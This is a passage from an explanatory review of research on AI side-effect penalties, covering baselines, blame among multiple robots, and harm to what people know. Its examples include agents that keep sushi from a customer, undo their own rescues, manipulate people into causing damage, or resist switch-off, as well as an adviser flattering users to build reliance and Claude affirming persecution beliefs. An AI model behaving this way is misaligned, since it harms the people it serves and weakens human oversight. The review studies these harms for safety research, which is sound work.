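The result can change if the weights express importance instead. Suppose the beaver needs the wood only after a flood, but then needs it badly. If the designer therefore gives the wood a weight of 10 and the fountain a weight of 2, the planner now gives up the fountain.

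A designer could also multiply probability by importance. The wood would then have a weight of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the fountain 0.35 × 2 = 0.7, so the planner would give up the wood again. This weighting is sensible for a fire exit, which people rarely need but need very much when they do. But it still counts an option only for the times when someone uses it, which leaves out the freedom to choose that Klassen and colleagues also want to preserve. Most people would object to a robot locking them in at night, even if they never went out at night.

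The truck has only three cleanings, so protecting an unlikely goal for its own sake may mean giving up a likely one. Importance weights are also harder to check than forecasts, because a designer can compare a forecast with what library visitors do but has no such record of how much a person's unused options should count.

Someone has to choose which goals to list, because the number of possible goals grows too fast to include them all. With only 20 facts, more than a million sets of facts could be an agent's goal, and the compilation needs bookkeeping actions for each. A shorter list leaves some goals unprotected, and the agent may even block those to keep the listed ones reachable.

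### Conditions that outrank the task

In all these compilations, the acting agent's goal comes first. If every route to the factory blocked all three animals, the truck would still drive there. Klassen and McIlraith point out that a planner could look for harmful facts that become true in every possible plan, and that finding one might be a reason not to pursue the goal.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, had already proposed conditions that could override an order. Their example is a software agent that, when told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files. They defined two kinds of condition:

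- **dont-disturb:** no action may make the condition false where it was true at the start. For example, every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. This ranks above the user's order, so an agent that can free space only by deleting files without a backup must refuse.
- **restore:** the condition may be false for a while but must be true again at the end. For example, an agent that decompresses files to search them must compress them again. This ranks below the order, so the agent may leave a file uncompressed if the task requires it.

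Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares the action's effects with each dont-disturb condition. If the action would delete a file that has no backup, the planner can add a step to copy the file to tape first, or look for another action. The check is fast, partly because the planner needs only an acceptable plan, while Klassen and colleagues' planner has to find the best one.

A dont-disturb condition also applies throughout the plan, whereas Klassen and colleagues' scores depend only on the final state. Klassen and McIlraith describe someone who leaves the front door open while out shopping, then locks it on returning. The final state is fine, but anyone could have walked in. Klassen and McIlraith define a measure that adds up the changes after every step, but leave computing it to future work.

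Weld and Etzioni's approach is weak because somebody has to write down each condition, which brings back the problem of listing bad side effects in advance. Their conditions also don't mention who needs the file. Planning researchers still use similar rules. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* develops faster ways to plan when a condition must stay false throughout the plan. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) gives the example of never placing a block on a fragile block, and *SLoSa* (2026) trains small language models to write robot plans that obey such rules.

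### Who writes the list of facts

If the planner's vocabulary has no fact for oil on a square, none of these methods can detect the harm to the animals. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expected this problem to change as computers began to learn planning models from data. When one person writes both the model and the goal, the goal usually mentions everything in the model that matters. Someone using a learned model may not know which facts it contains, so they may leave more out of the goal. But a learned model may also include many more facts, which would let the planner detect side effects the user never thought of.

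Language models can now turn a written description into a symbolic model that an ordinary planner can solve. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this approach and tries to improve it. A user who only types a request may never see the symbolic model's list of facts.

In software, automatic tests partly fill this gap. They check whether code that other people rely on still works, which is close to checking for policy side effects. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did favours that could harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the harm, but partly because the agents cooperated less. When the researchers instead told the agents which of their changes had broken the tests, the rate of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 87%.

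## Deciding which effects count as the agent's own

Krakovna and colleagues tested their future-task reward in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, but it took a longer path so that it could remove the sushi from the belt. Nobody can use the dish for a future task once the customer has eaten it, so the agent got a larger bonus by keeping it from the customer.

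The bonus depended on what remained possible, regardless of who had changed it. To make it depend only on the agent's effects, a designer needs a rule for deciding which changes count as the agent's own.

### Interference incentives

Krakovna and colleagues start from a *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. They define interference as departing from this baseline for any purpose other than the task. To test for an *interference incentive*, they set the task reward to zero, leaving only the auxiliary reward. The auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy.

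Their smallest example has two states, which in the restaurant would be "uneaten" and "eaten". By default, the dish is eaten after one step and stays eaten, but the agent can keep it uneaten indefinitely. The two possible future tasks, reaching "uneaten" and reaching "eaten", are equally likely, and γ is 0.9.

While the dish is uneaten, the "uneaten" task scores 1 and the "eaten" task, one step away, scores 0.9, so the average is 0.95. Once the dish is eaten, the scores are 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. The agent receives a tenth of the average, times β, at every step. Keeping the dish uneaten forever is therefore worth 0.95β in total, while letting the customer eat is worth 0.545β. The incentive to interfere disappears only if the "uneaten" task has a probability of 1/11 (about 9%) or less.

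### Counting only what would have been possible anyway

The remedy is to simulate the baseline policy alongside the agent, from the same start and for the same number of steps. This gives a reference state s′ to compare with the agent's actual state s. For each future task, the agent then imagines two copies of itself, one starting from s and the other from s′. The task pays only when both have reached the goal, so the slower copy determines the score. In a deterministic world, where chance plays no part, the score is

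min( V∗ᵢ(s), V∗ᵢ(s′) )

In the two-state example, the reference state is "eaten" from the first step on. If the agent keeps the sushi uneaten, the "uneaten" task now scores min(1, 0) = 0 and the "eaten" task scores min(0.9, 1) = 0.9. The average is 0.45, below the 0.5 for letting the customer eat. The totals become 0.50β for interfering and 0.545β for leaving the sushi alone.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that in any deterministic world, no policy earns more of this auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. The reward uses the smaller of two numbers, one of which is V∗ᵢ(s′), so the result can't exceed V∗ᵢ(s′), and an agent that follows the baseline always gets exactly that value.

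In the restaurant, the exact agent without a baseline took the sushi once per episode, and agents with the learned approximation took it 0.64 times on average. With a baseline, these figures fell to 0 and 0.05. As with the broken vases, the margin of ±0.07 around 0.64 suggests that some trained agents always took the sushi and the rest never did. The margin of ±0.01 around 0.05 is too small for such a split, so with a baseline many agents probably took the sushi occasionally.

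The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases, and it shouldn't itself break the vase in the other 90%.

Some future tasks need an intact vase. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives with probability 0.9 in the agent's own world and, independently, with probability 0.9 in the simulated reference world. Ignoring travel time, such a task can then be done in both worlds with probability 0.81. If the agent keeps the person out, that probability rises to 0.9, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere. The incentive would disappear if chance events had the same outcomes in both worlds, because the vase would then survive in both or in neither. A simulator can arrange this by reusing its random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues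 don't know how to arrange it outside a simulator.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) suggests comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single courses of events. In a chaotic world, comparison with one exact alternative would make every action's impact look enormous. But the probabilities can be the same even when a different agent causes the outcome. For example, if a person entering a room would break a vase one time in ten, an agent could keep the person out and break the vase itself one time in ten, and the probabilities would match the default.

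### Three baselines

The reference state can be the state at the start of the task, the state that would have resulted from doing nothing since the start, or the state that would have resulted from doing nothing instead of the latest action. AUP uses the third option, called the *stepwise* baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested all three in the restaurant and in a level where the agent's task is to save a vase from a conveyor belt. The table gives the results for penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility. Its last column is based on reasoning about an example, not on an experiment.

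| Baseline | Takes the sushi | Puts the rescued vase back | Has a reason to close the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | yes | no | yes |
| Inaction from the start | no | yes, with most penalties | yes |
| Inaction from the previous step | no | no | no |

Measuring effects against the initial state makes the agent responsible for everything that happens after it arrives, including what other people do. This causes no trouble for the losses-only considerate reward if nobody else acts until the agent has finished. But if flatmates use a shared kitchen while a robot with that reward is still working, the robot could gain by hiding the milk from one of them so that the next cook finds as much as there was that morning.

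Using inaction from the start as the baseline solves this problem but can lead the agent to undo its own work, which researchers call *offsetting*. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline. After saving the vase and collecting its reward, the agent therefore puts it back on the belt. Similarly, a robot might deliver medicine that a neighbour asked for, collect the reward, and then take the medicine away.

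The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it. To include delayed effects, the agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues describe an example of what this misses. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. Suppose breaking the vase incurs a penalty of 5 and closing the door lowers the agent's reward by 1.

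| Penalty | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction from the start | −5 | −1 |
| Stepwise, losses only | −5 | −6 |
| Stepwise, all changes | −5 | −11 |

With a stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty of 5 for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default, so if the penalty covers all changes, saving the vase adds another 5. Krakovna also gives a version with a car that speeds up towards a red light. The car receives the penalty for hitting a pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes.

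Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend inaction from the start, with a task reward that discourages harmful offsetting. In the vase level, the agent would earn a reward in every state where the vase is safe, so it would lose by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore other side effects.
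- Many tasks have no distinct state in which they are complete.
- An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

One proposal is to use a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others. The agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. It could close the door, because an open door is only a means of getting to the shop, but it couldn't put the vase back. This method requires a clear goal and a correct graph, and nobody had tested it when it was proposed.

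### When people depend on the agent

Doing nothing is a sensible default for a cleaning robot, but it would crash a car on a motorway, as Lindner and colleagues point out. A baseline of inaction from the start has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, an agent with a stepwise baseline incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but someone would have to write such a default for every kind of task.

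Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to represent what happens without the agent, even if that isn't safe. Bad outcomes that would happen anyway don't count as the agent's side effects, so a robot that stands by while someone chokes has caused none. This is defensible if the penalty is only meant to stop the agent from making things worse and the designer requires rescues in some other way.

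Letting an agent withhold help without penalty is much less defensible when the agent has created the need for that help. Suppose a robot has cooked for an elderly man for a year, and he has cancelled his meal deliveries. One evening it stops cooking. With a stepwise baseline, the penalty is zero because stopping is the same as doing nothing. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the penalty could reflect his loss, since without the robot he would still have the deliveries. But the robot would have to work out how he would have spent a year without it.

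A world "without the agent" could be one where the agent does nothing or one where it was never switched on. The two can differ, because a robot that stood motionless in a man's kitchen all year might still have led him to cancel his food deliveries if he expected it to start cooking. Some researchers therefore define the baseline as the agent never having been switched on. Turner has pointed out that people with a useless machine would probably try a different one, so the agent's measured impact could depend on what its replacement would have done.

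Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also compare outcomes with a world in which nobody deploys the agent, and this default includes the improvements people would go on to make. In their toy grid, the default is worth about 7.8 to people, of which about 4.1 comes from the present state of the world and 3.7 from later improvements. An agent that froze everything as it is today would deprive people of those improvements, but a penalty based on the initial state would record no change. They measure how catastrophic an outcome is by how far it falls from the default towards a course of events unrelated to what people want. That course is worth 0 in the grid, so freezing the world covers 47% of the distance (3.7 out of 7.8).

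### Paying for harm with help

Under the losses-only reward that Alamdari and colleagues proposed, an agent can sometimes gain by causing a harm and then cancelling it with help.

Suppose the next cook needs five steps to make dinner. The robot can save itself two steps by dropping her pan instead of carrying it carefully, but the broken pan would add three steps to her work. It can also spend one step heating the oven, which would save her three. Both caring coefficients are 1, there is no discounting, and each step has a reward of −1.

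| What the robot does | Robot's extra steps | Cook's steps | Reward, losses only | Reward, expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the pan | 2 | 5 | −7 | −7 |
| Breaks the pan | 0 | 8 | −8 | −8 |
| Breaks the pan, heats the oven | 1 | 5 | **−6** | −6 |
| Carries the pan, heats the oven | 3 | 2 | −8 | **−5** |

With the losses-only reward, the robot breaks the pan and heats the oven. Heating the oven increases its reward only if the cook is already worse off, so it helps her only to offset the damage. With the expected-value reward, help counts whether or not there is damage to offset, and the robot carries the pan and heats the oven.

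If the value function included everything the cook cares about, the swap would leave her no worse off. But a value function for one dinner leaves out tomorrow, when the pan will still be broken and the oven will be cold. She also never agreed to the swap.

One remedy is to measure losses for each goal separately, as relative reachability does. A loss on goals that need the pan then still counts, even if the oven is warm. Another remedy is to penalise each loss when it happens and never reduce the penalty afterwards. But this is the stepwise rule that gave the agent no reason to close the door, and it would also give the robot no reason to replace the pan. To encourage repairs without letting unrelated benefits offset a loss, the designer has to know what the person would accept as a repair.

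### Blame for what other people do

People also react to what an agent does. Turner considered a robot that pushes a vase within reach of a person, who then decides to break it. If the penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing from the start, the broken vase counts against the robot, because the person couldn't have broken it without the push. This penalty gives the robot a reason to stop people from doing anything that its own actions made possible, and Turner calls such an agent *clingy*.

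Turner then worked out a step-by-step comparison that leaves other people's decisions out of the robot's penalty. The robot no longer has to restrain anyone, but it can now get people to do the damage for it. For example, it could threaten someone until they broke the vase, without being penalized. Leaving out other people's decisions is therefore safe only if the robot can't manipulate those people.

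Turner saw this as a trade-off that better formulas might not remove. An agent could cause a forest fire by lighting it, persuading someone to light it, predictably provoking someone into lighting it, or starting a long chain of events that ends in a fire. An agent that could foresee everything would know the result in each case, so foresight alone wouldn't tell it where its responsibility ends. Turner suspected that any rule would need a judgement about which kinds of influence on people are acceptable.

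Krakovna was less sure that blaming an agent for people's reactions would make it restrain them. Restraining people is also a large effect, so the same penalty might instead teach the agent to avoid influencing them. Turner replied that it was hard to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset its own work. Whether the agent restrains people probably depends on the size of the penalty for each kind of effect. If the penalty is 1 for locking a door and 5 for something the visitor behind it might break, the agent will lock the door whenever it thinks the chance of breakage is above 20%.

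### Harm that no single machine causes

Several agents can together cause harm that none of them would have caused alone. The simplest way to assign blame is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if one agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to credit, rewarding each agent according to how much worse the team does when that agent is removed and the others stay fixed.

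The test can assign blame in odd ways. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could no longer have prevented the collision. The man who braked could presumably have avoided it by driving on, so he is responsible under the test, even though he was trying to obey the law.

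The test fails when there are more agents than the harm requires. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in multi-agent systems, points out that removing any one agent then changes almost nothing, so each gets almost no blame.

Turner guessed that a solution might resemble the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. It adds the agents one at a time, measures how much each changes the outcome, and averages those changes over every possible order. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility, and shows that an agent's share never falls when its influence grows. But an exact calculation requires covering every possible group of agents, and 25 robots can form more than 33 million groups.

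Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, developed a cheaper method called RECON. Their main example is a warehouse where robots carry shelves through a narrow corridor. One large shelf does no harm, but several at once block the way for human workers. The method has four steps:

1. Each robot works out the best policy for its own task and ignores everyone else.
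2. A central monitor, which already knows the penalty for each side effect, calculates the joint penalty for all these policies together.
3. The monitor divides the joint penalty among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, with its task first and its share of the penalty second.

For the third step, RECON changes only the features that matter for the side effect. It asks how low the penalty could have been if robot i had carried a different shelf, for example, and leaves the robot's position alone. Robot i's raw blame is

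bᵢ = ½ · ( R_max + R − lowest R that robot i could have achieved )

R is the joint penalty, and R_max is the largest possible penalty. A tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero. RECON then scales the raw figures so that the robots' shares add up to R.

Suppose the penalty is 6 when two or more large shelves are in the corridor and 0 otherwise. One other robot in the corridor carries a small shelf. The table compares three ways of assigning blame.

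| Method | Two large shelves: each large-shelf robot | Two large shelves: small-shelf robot | Three large shelves: each large-shelf robot | Three large shelves: small-shelf robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one robot | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| RECON | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Because every robot's raw blame includes R_max, RECON always assigns the whole penalty, even when no robot could have prevented the harm alone, but it also gives a share to a robot that contributed nothing. With three large shelves, RECON can't distinguish the small-shelf robot from the others. This is less of a problem in the experiments, where the penalty rises a little with every additional robot, so each robot can usually change it somewhat.

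Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in simulations of a warehouse, a kitchen and underwater robots collecting samples near coral. It reduced the joint penalty more than the methods they compared it with, and changing the policies of only some of the robots achieved much of the reduction. With 100 robots, RECON took about 12 minutes to solve the warehouse problem and about three and a half hours to solve the kitchen problem.

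Two real robots also ran on a map where they could not avoid every side effect. The table shows the share of states in which a side effect occurred. The RECON version used in this test had also learned to predict blame in situations it had not seen.

| Method | States with side effects |
|---|---|
| Task only | 40.3% |
| Remove one robot | 38.9% |
| Adapted considerate reward | 46.8% |
| RECON | 10.3% |

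The considerate reward did worse than no penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that the joint penalty was smaller with so few robots, which made each robot less cautious. Their adaptation also replaced other people's value functions with a figure based on the other robots' share of the blame, so the result is weak evidence about a reward that uses what people value.

RECON protects the warehouse workers only because somebody has already programmed the monitor to treat a blocked corridor as bad for them. It also puts each robot's task first, so the robots will keep blocking the corridor if every best route goes through it. It assigns blame only among machines whose rewards the designer controls. If a worker parks a trolley in the corridor because a robot has taken its usual place, the designer again has to decide whether the robot is to blame for what the worker did.

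## Harm to people's abilities through what they know and are told

A robot can stop a cook from serving dinner by moving the plates to a different cupboard. The robot hasn't broken, used up or blocked anything, but the cook won't find the plates if she looks only in the usual cupboard. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an *epistemic side effect* as a change in what someone knows or believes that was not part of the acting agent's objective.

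### Ignorance, false beliefs and harmful truths

Klassen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which such a change can do harm:

- **Ignorance:** someone changes your password, and you no longer know how to get into your account.
- **False belief:** someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, and you still expect to have it after dinner. An agent can also cause false beliefs by saying something untrue, or by doing something that onlookers misread.
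- **Harmful true belief:** Bob thinks the mall is closed, but that it would be safe if it were open. His virtual assistant tells him, correctly, that it is open. He goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease.

McIlraith (2023), in a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, argued that this kind of harm may be more dangerous than physical damage because it is harder to detect. People can see a broken vase and respond to it, but they can't see what someone else believes. For example, a driver who hears "turn right" may wrongly assume that the speaker has checked for cyclists.

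### A value that depends on what the person has seen

The considerate reward normally uses a value function V(s), which works if the next person can see everything relevant. If she can't, the same state can have two different values.

Suppose a robot moves the eggs from their usual shelf to a low cupboard. An omelette is worth 10 minus 1 for each step, and it takes two steps if the cook knows where the eggs are. If she saw the robot move them, the kitchen is worth 8 to her. If she didn't, she first takes three steps searching other places, and it is worth 5. The eggs are in the same cupboard in both cases, so V(s) is the same in both.

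Klassen and colleagues replace V(s) with a *history-state value*, V(h, s). The history h is what the person has observed, which determines what she will do. The state s determines what will happen when she does it. At the final step, the robot receives

α₁ · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · E[ V(h, s′) ]

E is the average over the value functions the person might have. The robot has to keep track of its whole path, because something the person saw early on may affect what she believes later.

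With this reward, the robot can avoid the loss either by putting the eggs back or by making sure the cook sees where they went. An ordinary V(s) gives the robot no reason to do the second.

### Five kitchen experiments

Klassen and colleagues tested the reward in a small simulated kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot cooked a meal and left, then a person came in to do her own task. She couldn't see inside closed cupboards and hadn't watched the robot. Each action reduced the reward by 1. The table shows how much reward the person lost because of what the robot had done.

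| Robot's reward | A: she wants dishes | B: she wants utensils | C: as A, but she checks only one cupboard | D: wet floor | E: expired food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 7 | 0 | task impossible | 10 | 8 |
| Considerate, assuming she sees everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Considerate, using V(h, s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In A, B and C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both, and treats the person as equally likely to want either. The task-only robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is fastest. The robot that assumes she sees everything leaves it all in the right-hand cupboard, which would be closer for someone who knew the items were there. The V(h, s) robot takes four extra steps to put each item back where she expects it.

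In B, assuming that the person was fully informed was worse for her than not considering her at all. The second robot moved the utensils to a more convenient place without her knowing, while the task-only robot happened to leave them in their usual cupboard. The loss was only one step, and averaged over A and B, she still lost 0.5 steps with this robot, against 3.5 with the task-only robot. But if she had wanted the utensils and checked only one cupboard, the move would have made her task impossible. The researchers didn't test that combination.

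In D, the floor is wet, and the person can see a warning sign but not the water. The first two robots knock the sign over, and she slips. The robot that assumes she sees everything has no reason to protect the sign, because it expects her to notice the water anyway. The V(h, s) robot goes around the sign, which takes two extra steps.

In E, if the cupboard door stayed open, the person would see food but not that it has expired. She would spend three steps getting it and lose another 5 by falling ill. The V(h, s) robot takes one step to close the door. This protects her on this visit by keeping her ignorant of the food, but the food will still be there the next time someone opens the cupboard.

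The caring coefficient α₂ was 4.01. With equal weights, the robot wouldn't have put the dishes and utensils back, because its four extra steps would outweigh the person's expected loss of 3.5. The researchers also wrote her possible policies by hand. In C she actually followed a simpler policy that the robot didn't know about, but putting things back where they belong works for many ways of searching.

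### False beliefs that cost no reward

This reward discourages a false belief only if the belief lowers the person's expected reward. Suppose a robot loses a box of old letters and tells their owner that they are in the attic. If he never looks for them, the reward does not penalize the lie. The method also cannot easily represent a person whose goal is to learn something, because it does not explicitly model her beliefs.

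A penalty on every false belief would be too broad. Klassen and colleagues point out that most people accept parents telling their children about the tooth fairy. A designer would also need a realistic model of belief, since people forget things, hold conflicting beliefs and miss obvious conclusions.

Symbolic planning can refer to beliefs directly. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith let a designer attach a weight to a condition such as "Alice wrongly believes that the door is locked". The planner looks for a plan that reaches its goal and has the best total weight. It evaluates truth against its own beliefs, so it can't detect a misconception it shares with Alice.

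The researchers tested the planner on puzzles in which agents move between rooms and make announcements, some of them false. In the largest puzzle, the plan grew from 7 actions to 32 when the planner also tried to give the agents true beliefs, and the planner satisfied 60 of the 64 preferences for those beliefs. In a separate run that rewarded misconceptions, it satisfied 52 of 64. Every preference in these tests had a positive weight. The researchers didn't test negative weights on misconceptions, which would discourage false beliefs.

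### When people come to rely on advice

A language-model assistant that only answers questions affects the world mostly through what people do with its answers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how such an assistant could reduce a person's power even though the person is always free to ignore it. In the paper's example, a driver checks an assistant's directions at first, but stops because they are usually right. A year later, the driver can't find the way alone.

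In the model, ε is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after every message:

new ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, for instance through flattery, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman measures the person's power as the value they can guarantee no matter what the adviser says, with ε held at its current level.

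In the simplest case, the person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task. If the adviser recommends the easy one, they follow the advice in a fraction ε of rounds and do the hard task in the rest. At ε = 0.3, they can guarantee only 0.7 per round.

The adviser's reward is approval, and people who rely on it approve more of the same answer. A flattering message is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 now, but it raises the person's reliance, ε, by 0.01 if they start with none. Each unit of ε adds 1 to approval in every later round. If the discount factor γ is 0.95 and reliance doesn't fade, the later approval is worth 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.19, so flattery increases the adviser's total reward despite the initial loss of 0.1.

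Flattery benefits the adviser only if the relationship lasts long enough. In a session of 15 rounds, the later approval is worth 0.097, less than the 0.1 the adviser gives up by flattering. In a session of 16 rounds, it is worth 0.102, so the best policy includes one flattering message, and ε reaches just 1%. If the relationship never ends, the adviser sends 64 flattering messages before it stops flattering, and by then the person follows the advice 47% of the time. At γ = 0.99, this rises to about 90%.

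Oberman compares three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Limits the loss of guaranteed value? | Removes the incentive to build reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking influence once, before deployment | no | no |
| A fixed cap on ε | yes | not if ε can still grow below the cap |
| Resetting ε after each session | not in general | yes, if sessions are short enough |

Neither a cap nor a reset undoes the results of advice the person has already followed. The general guarantee for a cap is also weak, because at γ = 0.95 it is informative only if people follow the advice less than 5% of the time.

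Checking each message for its immediate effect doesn't help either, because a flattering message can recommend what the person would have done anyway. A stepwise penalty on changes in behaviour would fail for the same reason. A penalty on reductions in the person's guaranteed value would apply, because that value falls as soon as ε rises. In the example with γ at 0.95, subtracting about half of the person's guaranteed loss from the adviser's reward would leave the adviser with nothing to gain from flattery. Oberman doesn't propose this penalty, and a designer would have to find a way to measure ε.

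The guarantee measures ability rather than welfare. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, the person does just as well as they would alone, but at ε = 0.3 they can guarantee only 0.7. They would have no protection if the adviser's recommendations changed.

The model may make reliance easier to exploit than it is in reality, because the person never decides to rely on the adviser less, however bad the advice turns out to be, and never uses the advice to form a better plan of their own. But the model leaves out two other harms, the loss of unused skills and changes in what the person wants. The thresholds of 15 and 16 rounds come from numbers chosen for the model, not from measurements of real users.

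### How assistants respond in HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants' replies support *human agency*, which the researchers define as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through their actions. They chose six behaviours and used a language model to write 500 user messages for each. Another model, o3, graded the replies, starting each at 10 points and deducting points for specified faults. The table gives the results for 25 models released between February 2024 and August 2025.

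| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | asking for an essential missing fact | 24.2% | 0–81.4% |
| Avoid value manipulation | accepting a user's odd but harmless values | 42.1% | 14.5–66.9% |
| Correct misinformation | pointing out a false claim in a paragraph | 39.6% | 12.6–85.3% |
| Defer important decisions | leaving a major life choice to the user | 39.2% | 2.1–80.5% |
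| Encourage learning | guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% | 8.9–62.0% |
| Maintain social boundaries | declining a role such as boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% | 9.2–93.5% |

Newer models did not always score higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored 89–94% on maintaining social boundaries, but the two Claude 4 models scored 13% and 24%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, where they averaged 25.1%. In those tests, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and the assistant lost points for steering the user towards money.

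The misinformation test comes closest to measuring epistemic side effects. Most replies neither corrected the false claim nor repeated it. A penalty that uses doing nothing as its baseline would usually allow such replies, because the user would have held the false belief anyway.

Sturgeon and colleagues later tested nine models from 2026 on 600 of the messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% and 71.3%, while the other seven scored between 30.9% and 44.2%. Every model scored higher when instructed to support the user's autonomy than when instructed to answer directly and avoid follow-up questions. The gap was largest for deferring important decisions, averaging 30 points. Developers can therefore change some of this behaviour with a sentence or two, and a company could use such an instruction to have its assistant make decisions for its customers.

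The benchmark measures only what assistants write. Its users are simulated and send just one message, so the tests can't show whether a person learns more or becomes dependent over time. People also disagree about what counts as support. When 468 people graded a sample of 900 replies, o3 agreed with their average more closely than individual graders agreed with the average of the others. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to train models to maximise the scores. An experienced user who left out a detail on purpose, for example, may prefer getting a quick answer over being asked a question.

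### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows any of this directly, so they mostly measured the *potential* for it. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations, and no researcher read them without permission. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, published these approximate rates:

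| Potential for distorting | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. In severe cases involving beliefs, Claude told users they were right to believe they were being watched or persecuted. In severe cases involving actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send to their partners or relatives, and users seemed to send them unchanged.

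The rates of severe cases are rough estimates. The grader was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level can cause a moderate case to be rated severe. Moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones for beliefs and about 50 times as common for actions, so even a few such errors could inflate the severe rates considerably.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users seemed to have adopted or acted on a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. They had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600, and some said they regretted sending a message that Claude had written. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never return to the conversation to say so.

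In most of these conversations, people asked Claude what to do or write and it told them, rather than pushing them towards something they resisted. A penalty on unrequested changes would miss much of this harm, because the users had requested the advice.

User ratings are a poor guide to the harm. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Approval fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average where they had adopted a false belief. Someone who doesn't know a belief is false has no reason to complain about it. These ratings fit Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval, although they don't show that reliance caused the higher approval.

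In the same sample, potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started rating conversations.

Their definition of disempowerment is based on outcomes rather than abilities. People count as disempowered if they send a message that doesn't reflect their values, even if they could have written a better one. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars because you have GPS doesn't count, so the study doesn't measure whether people lose skills they may need later.

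### Training an assistant to avoid these harms

The kitchen robots learned from a reward that accounted for a person's losses, but neither HumanAgencyBench nor the study of Claude conversations trained an assistant with such a reward. Some researchers propose training assistants to increase human power, which differs from penalising harm.

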